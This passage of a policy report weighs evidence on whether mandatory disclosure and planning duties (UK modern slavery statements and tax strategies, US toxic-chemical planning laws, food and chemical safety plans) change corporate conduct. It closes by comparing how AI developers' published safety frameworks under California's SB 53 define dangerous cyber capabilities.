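Companies did best on the topics that take the least investigation. Someone at head office can list the company's policies without contacting suppliers, but assessing risk requires finding out who the suppliers are and where they work. Of the 95 companies, 93 neither described mapping their supply chains nor announced plans to do so. Only the telecoms company Vodafone reached level 2 on as many as four topics. The delivery company Whistl cited background checks on its own employees and contract workers as due diligence, which would do little to find forced labour at a supplier.

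Two of the statements show how hard such documents are to compare. Babcock, an engineering company, wrote that it still believed its exposure to be low and that it had identified no instances of modern slavery that year. Hewlett Packard reported signs of modern slavery at eight suppliers, including recruitment fees charged to workers. Readers cannot tell from these findings which supply chain is better unless they know how thoroughly each company looked. A company that investigates thoroughly will often have worse findings to publish than one that does not, and section 54 does not reward it for the effort.

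Pinnington and colleagues concluded that the difficulty of discovering slavery mattered more than companies' attitudes to disclosing it. Mapping a supply chain with several tiers is expensive, and companies may not control suppliers far up the chain. These obstacles make it less likely that writing a plan will lead managers to discover risks, and most of these companies reported little searching in their statements.

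The grades have some weaknesses. The two researchers' scores differed significantly on due diligence and training, apparently because many statements fell on the border between failing and level 1, so those two percentages are less reliable than the others. The assessments also date from 2019 and 2020, before the government expanded its guidance. But if anything, the sample should have favoured good statements, because all these companies sold to the government, which wanted better statements and could in principle have bought from other suppliers.

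### Whether companies did more about slavery

The Modern Slavery PEC's researchers found that statements had grown longer and more sophisticated, but found no evidence that this necessarily meant more action. The longer statements also gave readers no further insight into a company's risks and preventive steps. The researchers warned that a lot of detail could give an impression of good practice and so deflect scrutiny. If so, a longer statement might leave the public worse informed than a short one, because a campaigner with limited time would investigate another company instead.

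A lack of evidence that companies did more does not show that they didn't, because a company may have trained its buyers or dropped a bad supplier without reporting it. A company may also have reported steps it never took. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre went further and concluded that the Act had not driven significant improvement in corporate practices. Its review is good evidence that companies published general statements that ignored the risks of their own sectors and regions. It is weaker evidence about their practices, since the statements reveal little about what happens in a purchasing department.

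A better study would compare companies just above the £36 million threshold with companies just below it, before and after 2015. It would need a measure of conduct that does not come from the statements, such as the number of supplier audits or the prices and deadlines that buyers impose. Few companies of any size publish such figures, and those below the threshold have no duty to publish even a statement.

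Defenders of the Act can argue that it worked inside companies, where outsiders would not see it. According to the explanatory notes to the *Modern Slavery Act 2015*, the government required board approval because it wanted support from senior managers, who are best placed to make changes. According to a July 2026 commentary on Mondaq, the Act focused managers' minds on risks that had not been a high priority, although for many organisations reporting has arguably been more about compliance than genuine risk management. The claim about attention is plausible, because a board that has to approve a statement on slavery will probably discuss slavery at least once. But none of these studies measured what boards discussed, or whether a discussion led anyone to change a contract.

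Slavery itself is even harder to measure. Pinnington and colleagues cite the International Labour Organisation's estimate that 25 million people worldwide are in some form of forced labour, and the Walk Free Foundation's estimate that about 60 percent are in Asia and the Pacific. Companies can struggle to detect forced labour even at their direct suppliers. No existing data would show whether the Act had reduced the number of victims in British supply chains by a tenth, so the lack of a measured fall is weak evidence against it. After a decade, though, its supporters have little more than plausible accounts of how it might have helped.

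### A tougher duty on the way

In July 2025, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that existing laws had not kept goods linked to forced labour out of the British market, according to Linklaters. The committee recommended a duty to investigate supply chains, a ban on importing such goods and a right for victims to sue.

The government has so far chosen to strengthen reporting. Its revised guidance, from around the start of 2025, separates basic "Level 1" disclosures from fuller "Level 2" ones and encourages companies to move from the first to the second. The guidance remains non-binding. In July 2025 the government added a voluntary template that lets a company write one report for Britain, Canada and Australia, where the law already prescribes reporting criteria. The lawyers writing on Mondaq thought companies might have changed their approach slightly since the new guidance.

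The Immigration and Asylum Bill, which ministers introduced in June 2026, would make the six topics compulsory on a comply-or-explain basis. According to Linklaters, it would also require the signatory to declare that the statement is accurate to the best of their knowledge and belief, extend reporting to large public authorities, and allow fines of up to £1 million or 1 percent of turnover, whichever is greater, for companies that fail to comply. For a company with a turnover of £10 billion, the maximum would be £100 million, far above SB 53's $1 million per violation. The version now before the Lords, UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill*, still has clauses on the content of statements and on enforcement.

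Ministers announced in January 2021 that they intended to introduce financial penalties, so companies have had more than five years' notice. British tax law has required published tax strategies to cover a set list of topics since 2016, and the results give some idea of what the new slavery duty might achieve.

### The duty to publish a tax strategy

Under the Finance Act, a large business must publish four things about its British tax affairs: how it manages and governs tax risk, its attitude to tax planning, how much tax risk it is prepared to accept, and how it deals with HMRC, the tax authority. The Act does not specify what the attitude should be, so a company could state that it accepts a high level of tax risk and still comply.

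The duty to publish a tax strategy covers businesses with a turnover above £200 million or a balance sheet above £2 billion, as well as the British operations of some larger foreign groups. A company that publishes nothing faces a penalty of £7,500, another £7,500 if it still hasn't published after six months, and £7,500 for each further month. These sums are trivial for a business of that size, and HMRC was relying mainly on public scrutiny. HMRC's *Interaction of the Code with other measures* gives the aims as board oversight and greater transparency towards HMRC, shareholders and consumers. A chief executive at HMRC told the Financial Times in 2016 that having to explain a tax strategy to people did affect a company's behaviour.

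*Brassneck and boilerplate* (2019), an early assessment by the campaign group Tax Justice Network, found many tax strategies of only a few hundred words that disclosed very little. Nike and Google, both under sustained criticism for their tax arrangements, published texts so similar that the only significant difference was the names of the companies and their subsidiaries. A campaign group is likely to pick out striking cases, and a company that publishes a thin strategy may still have changed its behaviour. Finding out whether the law changed what companies did required looking at the tax they paid.

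*Tax Strategy Disclosure* (Bilicka, Casi and colleagues, 2021) examined both what companies wrote about tax and the tax they paid. The final version, published in the *Journal of Accounting Research* in April 2025, covers 206 multinationals with headquarters in Britain, of which 69 had to publish a tax strategy and 137 did not, according to Forbes' *Increasing Corporate Tax Disclosures*. The detailed estimates here come from a December 2022 draft, which used 57 companies that had to publish and 63 that did not. The two versions agree on the main results.

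The researchers studied only listed companies, whose annual reports are easy to obtain and compare. They excluded small and medium-sized companies. They also excluded companies with sales above €750 million, because a separate duty to report tax figures country by country began for them in the same year, and the researchers could not have told which duty had caused a change.

### How the researchers measured words and tax

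Almost no stand-alone tax strategies existed before the law, so Bilicka and colleagues could not compare old ones with new ones. Instead, they studied what companies wrote about tax strategy in their annual reports from 2010 to 2019. Many large companies already discussed it there voluntarily. In 2016, 66 percent of the FTSE 100, the largest listed companies, disclosed their approach to tax and how they governed it.

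Annual reports often mention tax without discussing strategy. The researchers therefore picked out 2,534 sentences about tax strategy by hand, paired them with the same number of similar sentences about other tax matters, and used both sets to train a program to tell them apart. It classified about 91 percent of test sentences correctly. They counted a sentence as about strategy only if the program put the probability at 99 percent or more.

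The boilerplate score is the share of three-word sequences in a company's strategy sentences that also appeared in at least 5 percent of all companies' strategy texts that year. A phrase such as "the right amount of tax" raises this score. The specificity score is the share of words that name a person, place or organisation or give a date, sum or percentage. A mention of a disputed tax assessment in Poland would raise that score.

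Some of the measured increase in boilerplate could reflect a common format, because when a law gives every company the same four topics, they will use more of the same phrases even if each has something of its own to say. The specificity score is a useful check, since companies that were adding real information alongside the shared phrases would probably have named more people, places and amounts.

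The researchers measured tax avoidance mainly by the cash effective tax rate, which is the tax a company paid in a year divided by its profit before tax. A company that paid £20 million on a profit of £100 million has a rate of 20 percent. Legitimate reliefs can also lower a company's rate, but if the law had discouraged avoidance, the average rate of the affected companies should have risen. The researchers also used the book rate, which replaces tax paid with the tax expense in the accounts, and compared each company with others of similar size in its industry.

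They then applied difference-in-differences. In simplified form, they estimated

Y = β × (after 2016 × under the duty) + company effect + year effect + controls + error

where Y is the outcome for one company in one year. The company effect removes permanent differences between companies, and the year effect removes changes that hit all of them at once, such as a recession. The controls cover things like debt and volatility. What remains in β is the extra change among companies under the duty. If their strategy text grew by four sentences while the comparison companies' text grew by one, for example, β would be about three.

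This comparison is valid only if the two groups' disclosures and tax rates would have followed similar paths without the law. That is open to question, because the companies under the duty were larger and older and attracted more media attention. But the paths were similar before 2016, which is the best available check.

### More words and no more tax

Companies under the duty published far more text but did not pay measurably more tax. The 95 percent intervals below are approximate, calculated from the draft's estimates and standard errors.

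| Outcome | Estimated effect | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences on tax strategy | +2.8 | 0.9 | +1.0 to +4.6 |
| Words on tax strategy | +82 | 34 | +15 to +148 |
| Boilerplate, percentage points | +3.0 | 1.4 | +0.2 to +5.8 |
| Specificity, percentage points | +0.4 | 0.5 | −0.7 to +1.4 |
| Cash tax rate, main sample, percentage points | −5.8 | 3.7 | −13.1 to +1.5 |
| Cash tax rate, larger sample, percentage points | −3.3 | 2.4 | −8.0 to +1.4 |
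| Book tax rate, main sample, percentage points | −2.0 | 2.8 | −7.5 to +3.5 |
| Book tax rate, larger sample, percentage points | +0.5 | 2.0 | −3.4 to +4.4 |

The affected companies had averaged 5.3 sentences on tax strategy before the law, so 2.8 more is an increase of about half. The boilerplate share also rose by about half, from 6 percent, while specificity barely changed. These changes were in addition to the separate strategies that the law required, which averaged 784 words. A few of those strategies were informative. Macfarlane, a packaging company, listed each of its subsidiaries with its location, and the fund manager Jupiter published 11 pages. The consultancy RPS published one page, with only a few lines on its tax planning and its dealings with the authorities.

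The law's designers wanted companies to pay tax at higher rates. Three of the four estimates of its effect on those rates are negative, and none differs significantly from zero. When the researchers matched companies by size within each industry, the cash tax rate fell significantly in two of four versions, which would mean more avoidance. Because the result depended on the matching method, it doesn't establish that the law encouraged avoidance. A separate test compared companies just above and just below the size threshold and found a jump in the amount of text but none in tax rates.

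The final version of the study adds two findings, according to the abstract in *Top publication by Elisa Casi-Eberhard* (2025), an announcement by the Norwegian School of Economics. The stand-alone strategies tended to stay much the same from year to year, although companies' circumstances presumably changed. The law also increased media attention on the companies it covered, which its designers were counting on, but there was still no significant change in tax planning, even among companies with more reputation to lose.

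In the draft, companies whose cash tax rates were below the median before the law added about 170 words on tax strategy, while the others added 7, a statistically significant difference. The low-tax companies also used more boilerplate, but their tax rates did not rise. Readers who took a longer discussion of tax responsibility as a sign of a more responsible taxpayer would have been misled about the companies the law was aimed at.

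The one modest improvement was among companies that the media had largely ignored before 2016, where the share of specific words rose by 1.6 percentage points from a base of 2.7 percent. These companies may have written more specifically because they expected readers for the first time. However, the researchers could not show that they differed significantly from companies already in the news, and they did not pay more tax either.

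### How much the tax result proves

Neither the tax study nor the slavery studies found that the laws changed conduct, but the tax finding deserves more weight. Bilicka and colleagues measured conduct from the companies' accounts, independently of what companies wrote about themselves. They also used a comparison group to separate the law's effect from other changes affecting British companies. Their study had a good chance of detecting a large increase in the tax paid by companies under the duty, while the slavery studies could not have detected even a large change in conduct.

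Xia (2024) also applied difference-in-differences to listed British companies and reached much the same conclusion. The evidence was mostly compatible with no significant effect on tax avoidance, including among the companies most likely to respond. The two studies examine the same reform and probably many of the same companies, so they are weaker evidence than two studies of separate laws would be, although the result does not depend on one team's choices.

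The sample is too small to give either conclusion strong support. As a rule of thumb, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error, so the draft could reliably detect only a change of roughly 6 to 10 percentage points in tax rates. The companies' average cash tax rate was about 25 percent, so the law would have had to raise their tax payments by a quarter or more for the draft to detect the change reliably. Few people would have expected so large an effect from requiring companies to publish a tax strategy online.

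The estimates for cash tax rates are negative, so a rise of more than about 1.5 percentage points looks unlikely given their intervals. The intervals for book rates allow a larger rise, up to 4.4 points in the larger sample. All four intervals include a rise of one point. For a company with £100 million in profit, that would be an extra £1 million in tax a year, which could easily justify the cost of writing a strategy.

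The researchers also had to leave out the largest multinationals, which have the most elaborate tax arrangements and the best-known brands, and might have reacted differently to publicity. Some real changes would not appear in tax rates. A board might have started to review tax risks, or a tax department might have begun to consult HMRC earlier and had fewer disputes, without changing the amount of tax the company paid. The study does not test whether the law led to board oversight, which Parliament wanted as well as more tax.

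### Publishing figures instead of attitudes

In *Tax disclosure requirements* (Folkestad, 2025), Elisa Casi, one of the tax study's four researchers, says that the new text looks transparent but is difficult to verify. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a company has misreported its "attitude" to tax planning. This suggests requiring facts that outsiders can check, such as where a company has subsidiaries. They can point to a subsidiary missing from the list, and journalists can ask why it is in Bermuda. In 2010 the charity ActionAid reported that about half of the FTSE 100 had broken an existing duty to list all their subsidiaries and their locations. Almost all complied within two years, and Bilicka and colleagues cite research which found that the affected companies also reduced their tax avoidance.

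Country-by-country reporting requires a multinational to show its activity and its tax in each country, so a reader could spot large profits in a tax haven where the company employs hardly anyone. Some versions make the figures public, while others give them only to the tax authorities. Bilicka and colleagues cite several studies, some of them on European banks, as evidence that requiring companies to report figures can change their behaviour. Even confidential reporting appears to have led some multinationals to reorganise.

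More recent evidence is less encouraging. In 2021 the European Union agreed to require public country-by-country reports from multinationals with revenues above €750 million, which by one estimate account for about 95 percent of the profits shifted to tax havens. *Anticipatory effects of corporate tax shaming* (2026) compares listed European companies above and below that threshold from 2019 to 2023, again using cash tax rates, and finds little evidence of an effect. However, it covers only how companies reacted to the announcement, and they may react less to the prospect of exposure than to exposure itself. A new global minimum tax also makes the result harder to interpret, because it affects companies of about the same size.

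Figures may therefore work better than narrative, but the evidence so far does not show that they reliably do. Narrative can also be useful. *The Impact of Performance Reporting on Investment Behavior* examines another British reform, which required some companies on the London Stock Exchange to describe their operations and strategy in their annual reports. Companies that complied published more performance measures and commentary, and went on to invest more in intangible assets, partly because the fuller reports attracted long-term investors.

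Those readers had money at stake and a reason to reward what they read. Shareholders have much less reason to punish tax avoidance, since a lower tax bill leaves them more profit. The consumers whom HMRC hoped to reach would have had to find a company's tax strategy, see through the stock phrases and then shop elsewhere.

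## Planning duties in pollution control, food and workplace safety

Around 1990, several American states began to require factories to plan how they would cut their use and release of toxic chemicals. These laws let each factory choose its own measures, much as the British tax law lets each company choose its own strategy. Releases fell faster at the factories covered by the laws than elsewhere, which is the best evidence that an open-ended planning duty can change what organisations do. It is weaker evidence about the effect of publishing plans, because in Massachusetts, the best-known case, the public cannot read them.

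### How the Massachusetts law works

In the early 1980s, many residents of Woburn, Massachusetts, blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, trace the state's Toxics Use Reduction Act to the concern that followed. By the late 1980s the campaign group MassPIRG seemed likely to win a law banning or phasing out a broad range of toxic chemicals. Industry negotiated with the group to avoid bans, and the two sides agreed on compulsory planning instead. The legislature approved the Act unanimously in 1989.

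A plant that uses large quantities of toxic chemicals must analyse how it uses them and how they flow through the site, write a plan for using less, and report to the state on its planning. A plant that cleans metal parts with a solvent, for example, might compare the amount it buys with the amount it sends away as waste, find that much of the difference evaporates, and consider a lid for the tank or a water-based cleaner. A planner authorised by the state must then certify that the plan meets the Act's criteria. At least one trained person outside the state agency therefore has to read each plan, which neither SB 53 nor section 54 requires.

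A plant doesn't have to carry out any of its plan, but *Management-Based Regulation* cites a 1990s survey in which about 80 percent of plants reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified through planning. This is encouraging but weak evidence. A plant with one small project counts towards the 80 percent, the answers were self-reported, and some plants would have made changes such as replacing an expensive solvent without any law. To estimate the law's effect, researchers needed a measure of pollution and a group of plants that did not have to plan.

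### A public record of toxic releases

Since the late 1980s, a federal disclosure law has required American manufacturers to report how much of each listed chemical each plant releases every year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory. The law did not require any plant to release less. According to *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001), the EPA and most environmental groups took little interest in the proposed law because publishing information seemed weak compared with legal limits on pollution.

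Reported releases then fell by 46 percent between 1988 and 1999. They fell by 37 percent in the first five years but by only 10 percent in the next five. Graham and Miller describe other changes that may have contributed to the fall, which many people credited to disclosure. Air releases, more than half of the total, fell by 61 percent over the whole period, but the Clean Air Act of 1990 had imposed new controls on them. Three paper mills accounted for 40 percent of the fall in releases to surface water. One had closed, one was running below capacity because demand was weak, and the third had installed equipment under a settlement with the EPA. The toxic waste that manufacturers produced, most of which they recycled or treated, rose by 5 percent between 1991 and 1999, although their output rose by 48 percent.

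A national trend therefore cannot show what disclosure achieved, let alone what planning achieved. Economists who have tried to isolate the effect of disclosure disagree. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (Bui and Kapon, 2011) lists two studies that found strong effects and two that found little or none.

Planning laws are easier to study because plants in every state had to publish their releases, but only plants in some states also had to plan. Researchers can therefore compare states to estimate what planning added to disclosure, but not what planning would have done without published figures.

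### Plants that had to plan

Fourteen states adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared manufacturing plants inside and outside those states, just over 31,000 in all. Like the tax researchers, she compared changes over time rather than levels.

Plants that had to plan cut their total releases by more than the others did. In an earlier version of the research, the difference was nearly 60,000 pounds of chemicals. The plants that had to plan were also more likely to practise source reduction, which means changing a product or process so that it creates less waste. We would expect this if planning laws work by making managers study their operations, since a plant that only wanted better figures could have sent more of its waste for treatment.

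Coglianese reported that the extra cuts tapered off after about six years. This may be because manufacturers had made the quick, inexpensive changes first, and new processes or products cost more and took longer. EPA officials gave that explanation for the national slowdown, according to Graham and Miller.

The main doubt about Bennear's result is that the plants supply the figures. A plant can look cleaner by dropping a chemical from its report, so she also examined whether plants under the laws reported on fewer chemicals. A plant can do this without lying, because one that uses a listed chemical without making or processing it has to report only if it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year. If planning led a plant to cut its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,500, its real releases might fall by about a tenth, but its reported releases of that chemical would fall to zero. Planning laws encourage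 this kind of reduction, so they could make the recorded fall larger than the real one. The increase in source reduction suggests that something did change in the factories, although plants report that themselves too.

States also chose whether to pass these laws. If a state passed one because public concern was rising, the same concern might have pushed its factories to clean up anyway. Comparing changes accounts for permanent differences between states, but not for a shift in opinion at the same time as the law.

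### Hotlines, grants and fees

In *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, Bui (2011) used the same federal database to study a broader set of state programmes, following 7,157 plants that reported every year from 1988 to 2003. Average releases were about 40 percent lower after a state adopted a pollution prevention programme than before. But once she allowed for permanent differences between plants and for changes that affected all plants in a given year, she could attribute a fall of only 11.5 percent to the programmes, or 12.4 percent for releases that the Clean Air Act did not regulate.

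She estimated a fall of about 24 percent in states that had acted before 1990. In states that acted later, the estimated fall was only about 5 percent and was not statistically significant. Her explanation is that a factory in a late-adopting state might already have learned a cleaner method from a programme elsewhere, and so had less to gain when its own state acted.

Bui and Kapon's later version of the study corrected errors in how the database classified chemicals, and also measured this spread of knowledge directly. Knowledge seemed to spread mainly within industries and much less between neighbouring states. The table gives the later version's estimates of the effect of a state's own programme, with approximate 95 percent intervals calculated from the study's standard errors. It shows the coefficients as percentages, as Bui and Kapon do, which is only roughly right for large changes.

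| Plants | Releases counted | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states | All | −11% | −18% to −3% |
| All states | Outside the Clean Air Act | −18% | −27% to −8% |
| Early-adopting states | All | −28% | −40% to −16% |
| Early-adopting states | Outside the Clean Air Act | −23% | −39% to −7% |
| Late-adopting states | All | −9% | −44% to +25% |
| Late-adopting states | Outside the Clean Air Act | −10% | −46% to +27% |

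The intervals for late-adopting states are wide enough to include the whole range for early-adopting ones. The programmes may have worked better in the early adopters, but these data do not establish that they did.

The average effect across all states is better supported. When Bui and Kapon reran the analysis as if each state had acted a year earlier, the apparent effect vanished, as it should if the programmes caused the fall. But the effect is measured in percentage changes at individual plants, and a few very large polluters can cancel out many small improvements. In early-adopting states, average releases in pounds were about the same after adoption as before. Bui traced a similar pattern in her version to 15 plants, in industries including chemicals and metals.

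Bennear's and Bui's estimates need not match, because they measure the effects of different policies. Bennear estimated the effect of states requiring plants to plan, while Bui estimated the effect of states adopting any pollution prevention programme. Bui sorted the programmes into six types, none of which is a planning duty: technical assistance such as hotlines and visits from experts, educational outreach, grants, awards, filing fees, and penalties for failing to report. A plant in a state that offered a hotline but did not require plans would have been under a programme in Bui's study and part of the comparison group in Bennear's. If hotlines work, Bennear's comparison plants were improving too, which would make planning look less effective than it was. If states that required plans also gave more expert help, some of the benefit Bennear attributed to planning may have come from that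 help.

The samples also differ. Bui's main results cover only plants that reported for 16 years in a row, which account for about a third of the records in the database. She got similar results when she included the other plants.

Technical assistance was the most successful type of programme. Bui and Kapon associate it with a fall of about 20 percent in releases of chemicals that the Clean Air Act did not regulate, but found no clear effect on total releases. In Bui's earlier version, the result depended on how she divided the sample. In early-adopting states, technical assistance seemed at first to raise total releases, and it lowered them only when she excluded the chemicals that the Act regulated. The finding is plausible, since a factory that does not know how to replace a solvent can use an engineer's advice, but it is less solid than the finding that the programmes as a whole had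 an effect.

Some states also set a numerical goal for cutting releases across the state, with a deadline but no penalty for missing it. In the 11 states that did so, total reported releases rose after the goal was adopted and rose further after the deadline. Bui and Kapon found this hard to explain, but suspected the small number of states and the overlap with the Clean Air Act. The rise disappeared when they removed the chemicals that Act covers. There is no sign that the unenforced goals helped reduce releases.

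### What inspectors can check

The state laws relied on a certified planner and on figures that nobody could easily verify. Food and chemical safety rules give officials more to inspect, partly because companies have to follow the plans they write.

The American rules that let food processors set their own limits on contamination follow a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), which many other countries also use. A company that makes cooked chicken might choose the oven as a control point, set a minimum temperature and have staff measure it every hour. If the temperature falls below the minimum, the company must find the cause, correct it, prevent it from happening again and keep the affected meat off the market. It must also keep extensive records.

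According to *Management-Based Regulation*, American meat inspectors can check a company's safety plan in three ways. They can read the plan to judge whether it is adequate, read the temperature records to see whether staff followed it, and take their own samples and measurements to test whether the records are true and the meat is clean. Without the second and third checks, inspectors would miss a company that never measured temperatures or one that invented its records. A company does not need approval before it starts, but a poor plan can put it in breach even if it follows the plan faithfully.

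In workplace safety, the closest American parallel is the rule on hazardous chemicals that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted in 1992. American regulators began looking for new ways to prevent chemical accidents after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984. Under the rule, companies must analyse what could go wrong in each process that uses a dangerous chemical, rank the processes by factors such as the number of workers at risk, and write operating procedures for normal conditions and emergencies. They must also let workers see the procedures, certify the procedures every year, and audit their own compliance every three years.

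A similar EPA rule protects people who live near chemical plants. Officials can inspect a plant unannounced to check whether it has a suitable plan and has followed it. The EPA has also experimented with outside auditors, including engineers who work for insurers and so have a financial reason to care about accidents.

| Duty | Must the organisation follow its plan? | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
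| Massachusetts toxics plans | No | A certified planner reads the plan, and the public sees the plant's own release figures |
| Food hazard plans | Yes | Inspectors see the plan and records, and can test the product |
| EPA chemical accident plans | Yes | Inspectors see the plan and can visit to check whether the plant follows it |
| British tax strategies | No | The public sees the strategy and, for listed companies, the tax paid |

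Documents are easier to check than practice, but an inspector who looks only at files and training can overestimate a site's safety. Coglianese and Nash cite research on British sites that had adopted environmental management systems, which are internal rules that set goals, assign responsibilities and require training and audits. These sites kept better records and trained their workers better than similar sites without such systems, but they had just as many accidents and enforcement actions.

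Other studies of these systems are more favourable. Several found that American factories that adopted them cut their emissions by more than others did, and Coglianese and Nash judge that the evidence increasingly supports this finding. But most of these companies chose to adopt a system, and something else may have led them both to adopt it and to cut their emissions. The timber company Louisiana-Pacific, for example, introduced its system after the EPA had sued it over unlawful air releases, so either the system or the lawsuit could have caused its later improvement.

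Rules meant to prevent rare disasters are even harder to evaluate, because years without a disaster are little evidence that the rules work. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, suggest that regulators and industry track near misses, such as a small leak that a worker catches in time, and other warning signs. These may not be linked closely enough to major accidents to serve as legal limits, but they can help a regulator see whether its rules are having an effect.

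### Why pollution plans did better than tax strategies

The contrast with British tax strategies may come partly from the size of the studies. Bui found that state programmes cut releases by 11.5 percent. If the tax law had raised payments by the same proportion, the average cash tax rate would have risen from about 25 percent to about 28 percent, a change the draft tax study was too small to detect reliably. Even so, its intervals for the cash rate exclude a rise of nearly 3 points, though its intervals for the book rate do not. A larger study might have found a small effect on tax, but probably not one as large as the effect on pollution.

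The most natural explanation for the rest is that cutting pollution can save a company money, while paying more tax never does. A plant that loses less solvent, for example, needs to buy less of it. The Massachusetts environmental agency said planning was meant to find reductions that made economic sense for the plant, and many plants did carry out projects they were free to ignore. The gains also tapered off, which fits this explanation. A company that studies its tax affairs closely, however, is just as likely to find a new way to pay less.

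Yet neither Bennear nor Bui measured what the changes cost or saved, and fear of stricter law could have produced much the same pattern. Massachusetts industry had accepted planning to avoid bans, so companies had reason to show that it worked. Bui suggests that plants may have responded to the threat of new rules and lost interest when few appeared. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to know whether plants carried out only projects that paid for themselves or also some that lost money.

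An outcome that outsiders can measure is not enough by itself. Listed British companies publish audited figures for the tax they pay, and their tax rates still did not rise. The toxic release figures are less reliable, because regulators could rarely verify them. Measurement may still have helped. In 1998 the campaign group Environmental Defense launched a website that let people look up polluters by postcode and rank them. Graham and Miller recount that, almost at once, the head of the chemical industry's trade association warned its members that they would have to start making further cuts. But because the database covered plants in every state, comparing states cannot show whether planning works without public figures.

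The results for fees and penalties suggest that what plants report depends partly on whether regulators can check it. State penalties for failing to report were associated with a fall of about 23 percent in reported releases, and filing fees with a rise of about 22 percent. Bui and Kapon found that chemicals covered by the Clean Air Act, which regulators could monitor more easily, accounted for almost all of both changes. A fee gives plants no obvious reason to pollute more. It is more likely that plants in states with fees expected closer scrutiny of their reports and took care not to understate their releases. If so, some changes in the database reflect changes in reporting rather than pollution, and researchers would have missed this if they had not examined each type of programme.

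Expert help is the explanation that the data can test most directly, because only some states offered it. Bui and Kapon also found that each extra $100,000 in federal grants for state prevention work was associated with a 1 to 1.5 percent fall in average releases the following year. Nobody offered British companies comparable help with paying more tax. The evidence doesn't show that help can replace a duty, though. In *Effectiveness of Regulation*, a review for the Environment Agency in England and Wales, Gibson, Howsam and colleagues (2011) found few rigorous studies of advice from regulators. They report some consensus that advice should complement enforcement, and evidence that it works best when it comes from an inspector who knows the industry.

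The evidence also does not show whether plants would have gained as much from expert help without having to plan. A study would need to compare four groups of plants: those with both a planning duty and expert help, those with only the duty, those with only the help, and those with neither. Bui's estimates do not allow that comparison because she did not treat planning duties as a separate type of programme.

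Who will read the plan may also matter. A Massachusetts plant can write that a process is wasteful or a tank leaks without competitors or campaigners being able to quote it. British companies know that journalists may read their tax strategies, so they have a reason to use safe phrases. This difference could explain why planning taught factory managers something while writing a tax strategy apparently changed little. But the two laws also differ in country, decade, subject and the company's financial interest, any of which could explain the contrast. A better test would compare states that publish plants' plans with states that have otherwise similar laws but keep the plans private.

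Even the favourable results are modest. *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, by Bennear and Coglianese, describes the gains from flexible regulation, which includes emissions trading as well as planning duties, as "marginal and at times only potential".

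## What AI companies have published and how much it varies

AI companies were publishing safety plans before any law required them to. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major American developers promised governments to set thresholds for dangerous abilities, say which safeguards they would apply when a model crossed one, and follow what they had written. Gallagher recounts this history in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group.

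METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve published plans. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted six more companies that had made the Seoul promise without publishing a plan, including the French developer Mistral. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had not made the promise or published a plan.

### What companies published for SB 53

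Anthropic was the first major developer to say how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It released its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before the Act took effect. The framework sets risk tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for sabotage and loss of control. It also covers how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic said much of the content evolved from practices it had followed for years.

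OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after the Act took effect. OpenAI did not say in the announcement which document had served as its Californian framework until then. The new framework is about 20 pages long and also serves as the public summary that OpenAI must publish under the EU's Code of Practice.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card from a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and its internal use of models. Meta gave more detail on how it identifies threats.

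One clear effect of SB 53 is that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about smaller disasters than those they had chosen to address in their voluntary policies. OpenAI's voluntary plan, the Preparedness Framework, defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the California statute's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's voluntary policy likewise uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats, and leaves the statutory definition to its compliance framework.

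### How five companies define a dangerous cyber capability

The statute lets developers set their own thresholds, and their thresholds for cyberattacks differ widely. OpenAI's wording below comes from its 2026 legal framework. The wording for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI comes from their 2025 plans, as Stelling and colleagues quoted them.

| Company | What counts as dangerous | What follows |
|---|---|---|
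| OpenAI | In the highest of three tiers, a model can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against many hardened critical systems without human help | No release if the remaining risk is unacceptable, unless new safeguards "sufficiently minimize risk" |
| Anthropic | Its voluntary policy has no cyber threshold; its legal framework has tiers for "cyber offense" | No binding safeguards attached to the tiers, according to Gallagher |
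| Google DeepMind | A level of ability that brings a "heightened risk of severe harm" | A review before release, and safeguards that the company's response "may include" |
| Meta | "Automated end-to-end compromise" of a well-protected corporate network, if the model would "uniquely enable" it | Meta stops development if its safeguards fail |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or "over $1 billion in damages" from cyberterrorism or weapons of mass destruction | xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" |

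A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. OpenAI can test for this ability before release by giving the model well-defended software and seeing whether it breaks in. xAI's figure describes damage instead of ability, so xAI has to forecast what criminals would do with the model. Meta's threshold depends on what other companies' models can do. If a rival's model can already break into a corporate network unaided, Meta's model does not "uniquely" enable the attack, however capable it is.

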